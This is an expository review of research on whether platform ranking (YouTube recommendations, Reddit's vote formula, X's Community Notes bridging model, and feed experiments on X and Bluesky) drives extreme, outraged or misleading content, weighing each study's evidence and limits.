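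*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked 1,181 Americans for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. The participants had answered surveys and agreed to install a browser extension, which saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations beside the video and whether the person subscribed to the channel. Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited more people with high levels of racial or gender resentment, and more heavy YouTube users, than a representative sample would include, then weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

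Chen and colleagues used two lists of channels compiled by other researchers and monitoring groups. The 322 "alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. They range from anti-feminist channels to Joe Rogan's podcast, which accounted for over a fifth of the time people spent on alternative channels. The 290 "extremist" channels include white supremacist and Alt-Right ones. The boundary between the two groups is uncertain, since Munger and Phillips place Stefan Molyneux in the Alt-Lite while Chen and colleagues count his channel as extremist. The labels apply to whole channels, so a mild video on an extremist channel counts as extremist.

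| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15% | 6% | 44% |
| Share of all videos watched | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Participants who account for 80% of the views | 1.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Views from subscribers to a channel of that type | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Views that came from outside YouTube | 52% | 47% | 42% |

The last two rows overlap, because a subscriber can also arrive through a link on another site. Outside links are less specific to extremist videos than the paper's title suggests, since mainstream news videos received almost as large a share of their views that way. Subscriptions distinguish the groups more clearly. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel watched an average of 15 minutes of extremist videos a week, while other viewers of those videos averaged about two seconds.

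The strongest evidence for demand comes from a survey that many participants had taken in 2018. It measured hostile sexism with questions such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. Chen and colleagues' statistical model predicts about five seconds of extremist video a week in 2020 for people with the lowest score and 51 minutes for people with the highest.

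YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on what the person was already watching. Next to an extremist video, 54% of recommendations were for alternative or extremist videos. Such recommendations were very rare next to mainstream news and other ordinary videos, which made up about 97% of viewing. People watching extremist videos also favored these recommendations, which made up 74% of the ones they followed. The results of the experiment with counterfactual bots were consistent with these findings.

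Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit hole" events, in which a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These events made up 0.01% of all video visits and happened to 3% of participants. Those that ended at an extremist channel made up only 0.002% of visits.

### Can viewing records clear the algorithm?

In late 2020, most viewing of extremist channels on desktop computers came from people who already subscribed to such channels. *Examining media coverage of misinformation*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector project, concludes from research of this kind that user preference, not the algorithm, drives the consumption of misinformation. That conclusion is broader than the records support.

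The date matters because YouTube stated that its 2019 changes cut by 70% the watch time that came from recommendations to channels people didn't subscribe to. If that figure is right, the earlier total was more than three times as high. Chen and colleagues say they can't assess the earlier system and that susceptible viewers may have been radicalized before 2019. The 2018 survey doesn't establish whether resentment came first, because by then YouTube had been recommending videos to these people for years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel covers the earlier period but has no data on recommendations, so neither study shows what the old system recommended to real users.

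Research on Facebook has had a similar problem. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticize a well-known study of the platform's news feed around the 2020 US election. The study didn't account for temporary emergency measures that Facebook had introduced to limit false claims of voter fraud.

Subscriptions are also hard to separate from recommendations. Suppose someone discovers an extremist channel through a recommendation, subscribes, and watches 200 more of its videos. The records then show one view from a recommendation and 200 from a subscriber, although the 200 might not have happened without the recommendation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) makes this point about Chen and colleagues' findings.

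Counting people instead of views gives a different impression. Rabbit hole events that ended at an extremist channel happened to 1% of participants, but only 6% watched any extremist video. About one in six viewers of extremist channels therefore reached at least one such video this way, though it wasn't necessarily their first. For most of them it probably led to little, since viewers who didn't subscribe watched on average less than a minute of extremist video over the typical 19 weeks. But this average leaves out anyone who became interested enough to subscribe, because they then counted as subscribers.

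The true number of such events is probably higher. Chen and colleagues recorded recommendations beside videos but not those on the homepage, which are also personalized. They also couldn't observe phones, and 60% of YouTube viewing in early 2018 was on mobile devices, according to Google figures that Munger and Phillips cite. Their sample leaned left, which matters because most of the channels on the two lists are right-wing. Even after weighting, 20% of the people who installed the extension were Republicans, compared with 31% of everyone surveyed.

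Average effects can be misleading because a few people do most of the viewing. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) followed two large panels with tracking data and found no significant association between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But suppose a platform raised the political hostility of 0.6% of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and left everyone else unchanged. The average would rise by 0.12 points, which few surveys could detect, even though 600,000 people would be affected on a platform with 100 million users.

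Researchers can look for such effects by analysing heavy users separately. *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (AdNews, 2026) describes an experiment that reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months. Beliefs and polarization did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. This is evidence against a large hidden effect of misinformation over three months, but it doesn't show what years of watching extremist channels might do. Chen and colleagues can say little about heavy users, because 0.6% of their participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. That would be about seven people in an unweighted sample of this size.

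### Engagement per follower on six platforms

Browsing panels are expensive and have mostly covered YouTube. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), from the fact-checking organization Science Feedback, measures how people react to different accounts on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Accounts counted as "low-credibility" if they had shared at least two false or misleading posts, and as "high-credibility" if they almost exclusively shared reliable information. Science Feedback and its partners divided each post's total likes, comments and shares by the account's number of followers. They collected most of the posts in late 2025.

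Low-credibility accounts tend to have fewer followers, and small accounts often get more reactions per follower. Science Feedback therefore also compared accounts within four groups by size (two on LinkedIn). The last column gives the lowest and highest ratios across these groups.

| Platform | High-credibility: reactions per post per 1,000 followers | Low-credibility: the same | Ratio | Ratio among accounts of similar size |
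|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8.0 | 11 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| X | 1.3 | 11.9 | 9 | 2.8 to 29 |
| Facebook | 0.6 | 4.8 | 8 | 4.2 to 8.1 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 3 | 1.5 to 4.6 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27.0 | 2 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 (not significant) | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Account size explains part of the gap between low- and high-credibility accounts on YouTube and most of it on TikTok, where only the largest low-credibility accounts had an advantage. On Facebook and X, low-credibility accounts did much better at every size. On LinkedIn, high-credibility accounts got at least twice as many reactions as low-credibility accounts of similar size.

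LinkedIn is an exception even though its feed also ranks posts partly by predicted engagement, which suggests that such ranking doesn't always favour unreliable accounts. LinkedIn users post under their professional identities, where colleagues and employers can see them, and this may discourage them from sharing or applauding dubious claims. The evidence is also thin, because LinkedIn's low-credibility accounts averaged only 5,000 followers and none was among the platform's most-viewed accounts in the study. The comparison can't show whether the difference comes from LinkedIn's ranking, its users or its small supply of misinformation.

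Misinformation is also only a partial proxy for extreme content. Health claims made up 43% of the false or misleading posts that fact-checkers found, and about 80% on Instagram. An account that twice claimed that lemon "detoxifies the body" would count as low-credibility, even though that claim is not politically extreme. The fact-checkers labelled hate speech or incitement as "abusive" and counted it as misinformation only if it also contained a false claim, so an account could call for attacks on migrants every day without counting as low-credibility.

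Nor do reactions measure exposure. Reactions per follower depend on how many people see a post and on how readily those people respond:

reactions per follower = views per follower × reactions per view

Science Feedback found that low-credibility accounts on X got about ten times as many reactions per follower as high-credibility accounts but only about five times as many views per follower, so each view was about twice as likely to produce a reaction. On TikTok, both ratios were about two, so people who saw low-credibility accounts' posts were no more likely to react than people who saw high-credibility accounts' posts. On YouTube, the ratio for views was about five, and Science Feedback gives the ratio for reactions as 11 in one place and 8 in another.

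Science Feedback treats the gap in reactions as a sign of algorithmic amplification. The gap in views is better evidence, because it shows that the posts travelled further relative to the accounts' followings. But reposts, searches and links from other sites also bring views, and the study has no baseline feed to separate their effect from that of ranking. Counting per post can also mislead, since a newspaper that posts forty times a day may get few reactions to each post because its followers can't react to everything.

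More reactions didn't consistently bring more followers either. On X, low-credibility accounts grew by 1.4% a month and high-credibility ones by 0.4%. On TikTok, the high-credibility accounts grew faster, and on the other four platforms the growth rates didn't differ significantly.

### Producers who learn what spreads

Platform design can influence what people produce, for example through decisions about whom to pay, so explanations based on user supply and demand need not compete with those based on design. On YouTube, 81% of eligible low-credibility channels appeared to earn advertising revenue, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. Withdrawing this revenue can have side effects. Munger and Phillips report that when YouTube stopped placing advertisements on many political videos, it encouraged creators to rely on donations and super chats,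 which reward a devoted following.

Munger's later work moves away from treating supply and demand as separate forces. *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) emphasizes that creators constantly see likes, views and comments, and describes radicalization as the result of faster feedback, with creators and audiences "radicalizing each other". Elsewhere, Munger argues that the largest effect of social media, by far, is how audiences influence producers. This is also a feedback loop, but it changes the producer instead of the recommendations, and it could operate on a platform with no ranking.

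The right response to extreme videos depends on why people make them. In a project for the Social Data Research Fellowship, Munger proposed to test whether the comments on a channel's earlier videos predict the content of its later ones. He reasons that removing the revenue from extreme videos should be enough if their producers mainly want money, but that YouTube would have to demote or ban the producers if most of them are committed ideologues. After mid-2017, Alt-Lite and Alt-Right channels uploaded more videos while their audiences shrank, which suggests that views alone don't control supply. The remaining viewers commented at a high rate, so the creators may have been responding to their encouragement.

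Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds ranking to this loop. He argues that ranking systems reward some messages, so people who post learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes the information available to everyone. Formal models of creators predict similar behaviour. Clementson therefore thinks mixed findings about short-term persuasion are compatible with serious harm to the wider supply of information. An experiment that gives half its participants a different feed would not detect this harm, because both halves see posts by creators who have already adapted to the usual ranking.

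Clementson's argument also affects how to interpret viewing records. The subscribers in Chen and colleagues' study chose their channels, but the creators of those channels had spent years learning which videos YouTube would spread. If some of those creators became more extreme because of how YouTube ranked videos, part of the user demand in the records is for content that the platform helped to create. The argument doesn't establish how large that part is. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the same creators' videos from before and after a change in ranking.

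## Communities that rank by voting

On a forum such as Reddit, the upvotes that encourage a writer also raise the post's rank, and the system doesn't predict what individual readers will do. Voting also counts different things from the weighted sum behind most feeds. An angry reply doesn't raise a post, a downvote lowers it, and people who read without voting have no influence.

### What an early vote is worth

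Reddit published the code for its "hot" ranking, although the site may sort posts differently today. Miller's *Deriving the Reddit Formula* sets out the rule, which for a post with more upvotes than downvotes is:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (seconds from a fixed moment in 2005 to the time of posting) / 45,000

If downvotes outnumber upvotes, the size of the gap counts against the post instead. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to tie with one submitted 12.5 hours later. A post from 8 a.m. with 100 net votes ties with one from 8:30 p.m. that day with 10.

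The logarithm makes early votes far more valuable than later ones, and a comment in Blender's copy of the code gives this as its purpose. One extra vote is worth as much as posting later by the following amount:

| Net votes before | Net votes after | Equivalent to posting later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 10 | 11 | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 101 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 20 seconds |

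The few members who look through new posts therefore have a large say in what everyone else sees.

The formula can also rank a post with many votes above one that a larger share of voters liked. Suppose one post has 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes, and another of the same age has 15 upvotes and no downvotes. Reddit's formula ranks the first post higher because it has 20 net votes and the second has 15. Miller's alternative scores a post by the chance that the next reader will like it minus the chance that they will dislike it. This amounts to dividing net votes by total votes plus two, which gives the first post 0.20 and the second 0.88.

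### One vote attracts others

Early votes also influence later voters directly. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. The researchers gave some new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. The fake upvotes made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

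Reddit's own users may be less forgiving. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger picked a new post every two minutes for five months and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Upvotes raised final scores there too, but downvotes lowered them.

Neither experiment shows a bias toward extreme content. A lucky first vote helps a calm post as much as a hostile one. Herding magnifies the tastes of whoever votes early, so whether it favors extreme content depends on who those people are.

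### What members reward, and what writers learn

r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit closed in 2020, is an example of a community with uniform views. Gaudette and colleagues, in *Upvoting Extremism*, compared its most upvoted posts with a random sample, which helps to separate what members rewarded from what they merely wrote. They found that voting promoted extreme hostility toward two groups, Muslims and the political left, and continually validated far-right views.

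The forum's rules also contributed, however. An earlier *Upvoting Extremism* presentation (2018) attributes the absence of dissenting views to rules against anti-Trump content. Those rules gave people who might have downvoted these posts good reason to stay away. The study also can't show whether members became more extreme or already held these views when they joined.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. When a user's outrage earned twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. The estimate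 controls for how often people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets.

The effect was small, and even smaller for people who had been tweeting longer. The likes were also not a pure vote, because Twitter's ranking influenced how many people saw each tweet.

Two experiments with 240 participants give clearer evidence that likes influence what people post. Each participant chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect likes. When outrage earned more likes, people chose it increasingly often. When neutral tweets earned more, as they did for half the participants in one experiment, people learned to post those.

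People also copied what they saw. Participants who had first scrolled through a feed of mostly posts expressing outrage favoured outrage by about five to one in their first choice, before they had received any likes. On Twitter, users in networks of ideologically extreme accounts expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology, and responded less to likes. They may have joined those networks because they were already angry, but a newcomer would still have many examples of outrage to imitate.

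### Same rule, different voters

Rankings depend heavily on who votes. Suppose 100 people from two political camps, A and B, vote on two posts. The calm post gets upvotes from 20% of each camp and no downvotes. The hostile post attacks camp B, so half of camp A upvotes it and half of camp B downvotes it.

| Voters | Do downvotes count? | Hostile post | Calm post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 from A, 10 from B | Yes | 40 | 20 |
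| 50 from A, 50 from B | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | No | 25 | 20 |

The hostile post ranks first whenever camp A casts more than 70% of the votes. That share depends as much on turnout as on membership. If the forum's readers are evenly divided but camp A votes three times as often, camp A casts 75% of the votes and the hostile post ranks first.

Without downvotes, the hostile post would rank first in the mixed forum too. In a lopsided forum, however, the majority's downvotes would push down a post that criticizes the majority, and its author would lose "karma", Reddit's public measure of reputation. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), which examines arguments about guns on Reddit, warns that this can discourage legitimate disagreement and suggests hiding or removing downvotes. That seems sensible where one side dominates, but where the sides are balanced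 it would remove a useful defence against hostile posts.

If each camp has its own forum, each can vote its own hostile post to the top, even if a shared forum would have rejected both. Separation can also reinforce itself if members leave when their posts keep ranking low, as in Törnberg's model of segregating communities.

Evidence from Reddit suggests that it matters who votes. *Cura* (2023) tests a system that selects posts according to the votes of chosen members. When the system selected from the same pool of r/politics posts for different groups of voters, the resulting feeds had very different content. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, estimate that nearly half of Reddit's political talk happens in forums where politics makes up less than a quarter of the content. Even replies to political opponents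 in non-political forums were less toxic, on average, than replies between allies in political ones. Moderators and subject matter also differ between those forums, so voters can't account for the whole difference, but Reddit's voting system clearly doesn't produce the same tone everywhere.

### Counting agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking changes how votes count without changing who may vote. The best-known example is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, in which volunteers on X write short notes to correct misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group of allies could push a note through. In February 2022 it switched to the model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe:

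predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, which the system infers entirely from the ratings. People who rated the same notes alike end up close together. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain. X shows a note to the public if i_n is at least 0.40.

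Community Notes uses matrix factorization, as does Kalimeris and colleagues' model of growing preferences. A recommender uses f_u × f_n to find items that suit a person's viewpoint, whereas Community Notes estimates that match to exclude it from a note's score.

Suppose a rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, every rater's position is either +1 or −1, and μ + i_u = 0.3 for every rater.

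| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Overall | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shared note | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

The one-sided note averages 1 from one camp and 0 from the other. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting 0.3 leaves a helpfulness of 0.2. The new rule rejects this note and recommends the shared one, the reverse of what the old rule would have done.

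If only the +1 side had rated the note, that side's enthusiasm could reflect either quality or partisanship. The model favors the second explanation because it penalizes large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n. In the example, it would attribute about 0.58 of the enthusiasm to viewpoint and only 0.12 to helpfulness, so the note would stay hidden until the other side approved.

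### How well bridging works on X

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on people who weren't contributors. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. But Twitter used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect, and in a later survey the reduction was 26%. In a separate trial on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

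The new rule may also have changed the contributors. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared several months before the switch with several months after it. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply split into two camps, even among people active in both periods. The negative share of contributors' interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but their disagreements followed partisan lines less predictably.

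Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors adapted to the new incentive. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the negativity: new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by rating accurately, and finding a flaw takes less work than checking a source. Their comparison has no control group, and Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. Notes about the war may have divided contributors differently from notes about American politics.

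Requiring agreement across camps leaves many posts without a visible note. Research that Bertani and colleagues cite found that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, and that the note appears an average of 26 hours after the post. Reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours, so if they keep declining at that rate, about 95% happen before the average note appears.

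The model can also miss important disagreements among raters. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters were divided by what looks like trust in institutions as well as by left and right. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on trust and 11.7% of those most divisive. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Others may have appealed to both left and right but split raters over whether to believe a health agency. Someone has to decide which of these divides a note must bridge.

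Voters can still organize. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note unhelpful. The note, which had been public, lost that status within about a day, though the appeal may not have been the reason. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

The system ignores raters whose judgements too often differ from the eventual outcome. This removes careless and malicious raters, but it can also remove people who are right when most others are wrong. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) therefore proposes weighting raters by how consistent they are instead of how often they agree with the majority.

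### Five ways to rank the same posts

Community Notes attaches corrections to posts and doesn't rank a feed. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested bridging on a small feed, in an experiment that they published again in 2026. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their opinion on each topic, read three of the arguments and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings:

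- random selection
- the most votes of any kind, up or down
- the most upvotes from the reader's own political side
- bridging, which chose posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes
- "intelligence-based" ranking, which chose posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over

On the three opinion topics, such as gender-neutral bathrooms, the researchers measured whether views converged. On the three forecasting topics, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, they measured accuracy. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and counted how often one ranking's group did better than another's, so a result of 50% means no difference.

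| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement | Intelligence-based: more accurate group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35% | 67% |
| Most votes of any kind | 38% | 17% |
| Most upvotes from own side | 65% | 60% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – |
| Bridging | – | 57% |

Bridging beat only the feed of own-side favourites, and it was worse than random selection at building agreement. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures this is true only in comparison with the own-side version of engagement-based ranking. The feed ranked by votes of any kind produced much better forecasts, even though participants found its posts the least civil and the most emotional.

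The clearest result is that the own-side feed led to the least agreement and the least accurate forecasts, even though people gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. Burton and colleagues treat this condition as a stand-in for personalized engagement ranking. A forum whose members already agree with each other works the same way when it ranks posts by upvotes.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a result would hold up in a new experiment, because each condition had about 200 people and the groups of 100 overlapped heavily. Three forecasts are also too few to show that a ranking improves accuracy in general. The experiment used a weak version of bridging that rewarded balance and ignored the amount of approval, so a post with five upvotes from each side would have beaten one with 120 from liberals and 100 from conservatives. Community Notes requires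 substantial approval as well as balance.

Agreement isn't always desirable either. Burton and colleagues give the example of a forecast about rising sea levels, where a society gains nothing by agreeing on the wrong answer. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), Lorenz-Spreen also says that a better algorithm has little value if users leave the platform. Only a trial on real feeds can test whether they leave, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports one.

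### Another objective, with self-selected voters

Reddit's formula gives an upvote a weight of 1, a downvote −1 and a reply 0, and adds a bonus for being recent. This is an objective like any other, so in that sense voting isn't a separate cause of extreme content. Voting is distinctive because the people whose reactions count have selected themselves by joining a forum, staying in it and choosing to vote.

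Engagement ranking also has self-selected voters, because people with strong views react more. Personalization can recreate a uniform group of voters without a forum, as Burton and colleagues' own-side feed did. Whittaker and colleagues found no significant change on Reddit, but that doesn't settle the matter because their finding concerns personalization.

Replacing a vote-based ranking with a chronological one would remove only part of voters' influence. Writers would still learn from visible likes what their audience enjoys, and reposts would still spread some posts further than others, as they did among Larooij and Törnberg's agents.

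## Field experiments that change the feed for real users

Ranking strongly and fairly consistently affects which posts people see, but its effects on their political attitudes are small and inconsistent. On Bluesky, engagement ranking increased moral outrage in people's feeds by nearly 80% after the 2024 US election. On X, moving hostile posts up or down changed people's warmth toward the opposing party by two or three degrees on a 100-degree scale. When researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users in 2020, they detected no change in political attitudes.

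### What Twitter's ranking added

Researchers can measure part of ranking's effect without changing anyone's feed by comparing two feeds the same person could have had. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension. The extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

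| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Animosity toward the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
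| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much the chronological tweets typically differed from one another. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.24 would make it more partisan than about 59%. These effects are clear but moderate, and they concern anger, partisan slant and hostility rather than extreme content in the strict sense.

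The ranked tweets made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, since platforms tend to keep the versions of a feed that bring users back. Readers also valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

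The weights on likes and replies may not explain all of these differences, because only the ranked feed included tweets from accounts people didn't follow. Earlier ranking had also probably influenced whom people followed, which would make the measured effects too small. Both problems are common in comparisons with a chronological feed.

### A feed built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the survey answers. For each tweet, participants had said whether they wanted to see more like it, and the researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. They took the ten highest-scoring tweets from each person's pool of about twenty and broke ties at random. Someone who said yes to six tweets and was indifferent to eight would get the six and a random four of the eight.

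The feed ranked by users' stated preferences contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and animosity than the engagement feed. The engagement feed therefore showed people more angry tweets than they would have picked on reflection.

However, almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. The stated-preference feed also did not significantly improve how readers felt about either party, compared with the engagement feed. Readers' demand for partisan hostility therefore seems to be partly a considered preference rather than a reflex, as the user-demand explanation predicts.

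Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without animosity. The feed then contained far less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side. In the example above, the rule would pick the four least hostile of the eight tweets instead of picking four at random. This doesn't override anyone's wishes, because it only affects the choice between tweets that people rated equally.

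This was a simulation with a very small pool of tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had selected. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used the feed, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again, much as the model of impulsive and reflective selves would suggest. A company that counted only clicks would have picked the version that people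 were less willing to use again.

### Replies and people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's ranking with what people say matters to them. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They then estimated how much expressing each value affected a post's chance of being selected for the "For You" feed from a pool of posts by accounts the user followed. Because the pool contained only those posts, strangers' posts can't explain the result, though they might in the comparison by Milli and colleagues.

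The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. People's own values agreed moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30), but disagreed slightly with the values the ranking favoured (−0.15). X tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

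| Agreement with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but this wasn't true of their replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X's code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone reacts to 1,000 posts, 68 times with a reply, and every other reaction counts as one like, the replies are worth up to 1,836 points and everything else 932. If X's predictions matched this behaviour, replies would have up to about twice as much influence on the feed as all other reactions combined, despite being the rarest reaction and the least representative of people's values.

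Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop, especially for Democrats, in which users reply to posts they object to and X shows them more such posts because they replied. A statement by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports part of this account. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that X had since changed it, as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

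The study is observational, however, and its evidence on replies is limited. The researchers analysed 961 reactions from 149 people, so a share of 6.8% would be only about 65 replies. The pattern could also arise without a personal feedback loop. If X promoted conservative values to everyone, the feed would fit Democrats' values worse even if they never replied to anything. Either explanation could account for the results of a replication, in which the ranking agreed very slightly with Republicans' values (0.04) and still disagreed with Democrats' (−0.20).

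Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* claims more than the study found when it states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of their reactions were likes and reposts of posts that fitted their values. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem lies more in the ranking objective, which gave too much weight to a small number of angry replies, than in what users generally want.

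Feeds can also rank posts by users' stated values. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let users set how much each value counts. The resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", a risk similar to the one Milli and colleagues found in their stated-preference feed.

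### Three feeds that researchers built on Bluesky

Neither of these teams could alter the formula it was studying. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders write their own feeds, so researchers there can decide exactly what each feed rewards. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment led by William Brady, who also led the 2021 research on how likes teach people to express outrage. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, the team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds:

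- an engagement feed, modelled on the ranking that X and Meta use
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, designed to reduce the influence of extreme users

Moral outrage and political content increased the most under engagement ranking. They were about 37% higher than in the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% higher after it. If 10% of posts in the chronological feed had expressed outrage, the share under engagement ranking would have been about 14% before the election and 18% after it.

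The growth over time may reflect a feedback loop, but the election could also explain it. If people posted more outrage once the result was known, more of it was available to rank, and the system could have promoted it more strongly without learning anything new about its users. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to start some people on an engagement-based feed after the election and compare it with feeds that had been running for weeks.

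Users of the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But they didn't post, like or share differently from people with the other feeds. In the 2021 laboratory experiments, a feed with more outrage made people more likely to express outrage. However, those participants had to choose a tweet each time, while Bluesky users could say nothing.

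The third feed exposed people to less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed did. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. It's less clear which part of the design caused these results. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* quotes Brady as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of politically extreme users. But according to Northwestern University, the feed demoted very frequent posters and also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, limiting the influence of a few accounts may not be enough to produce the same results.

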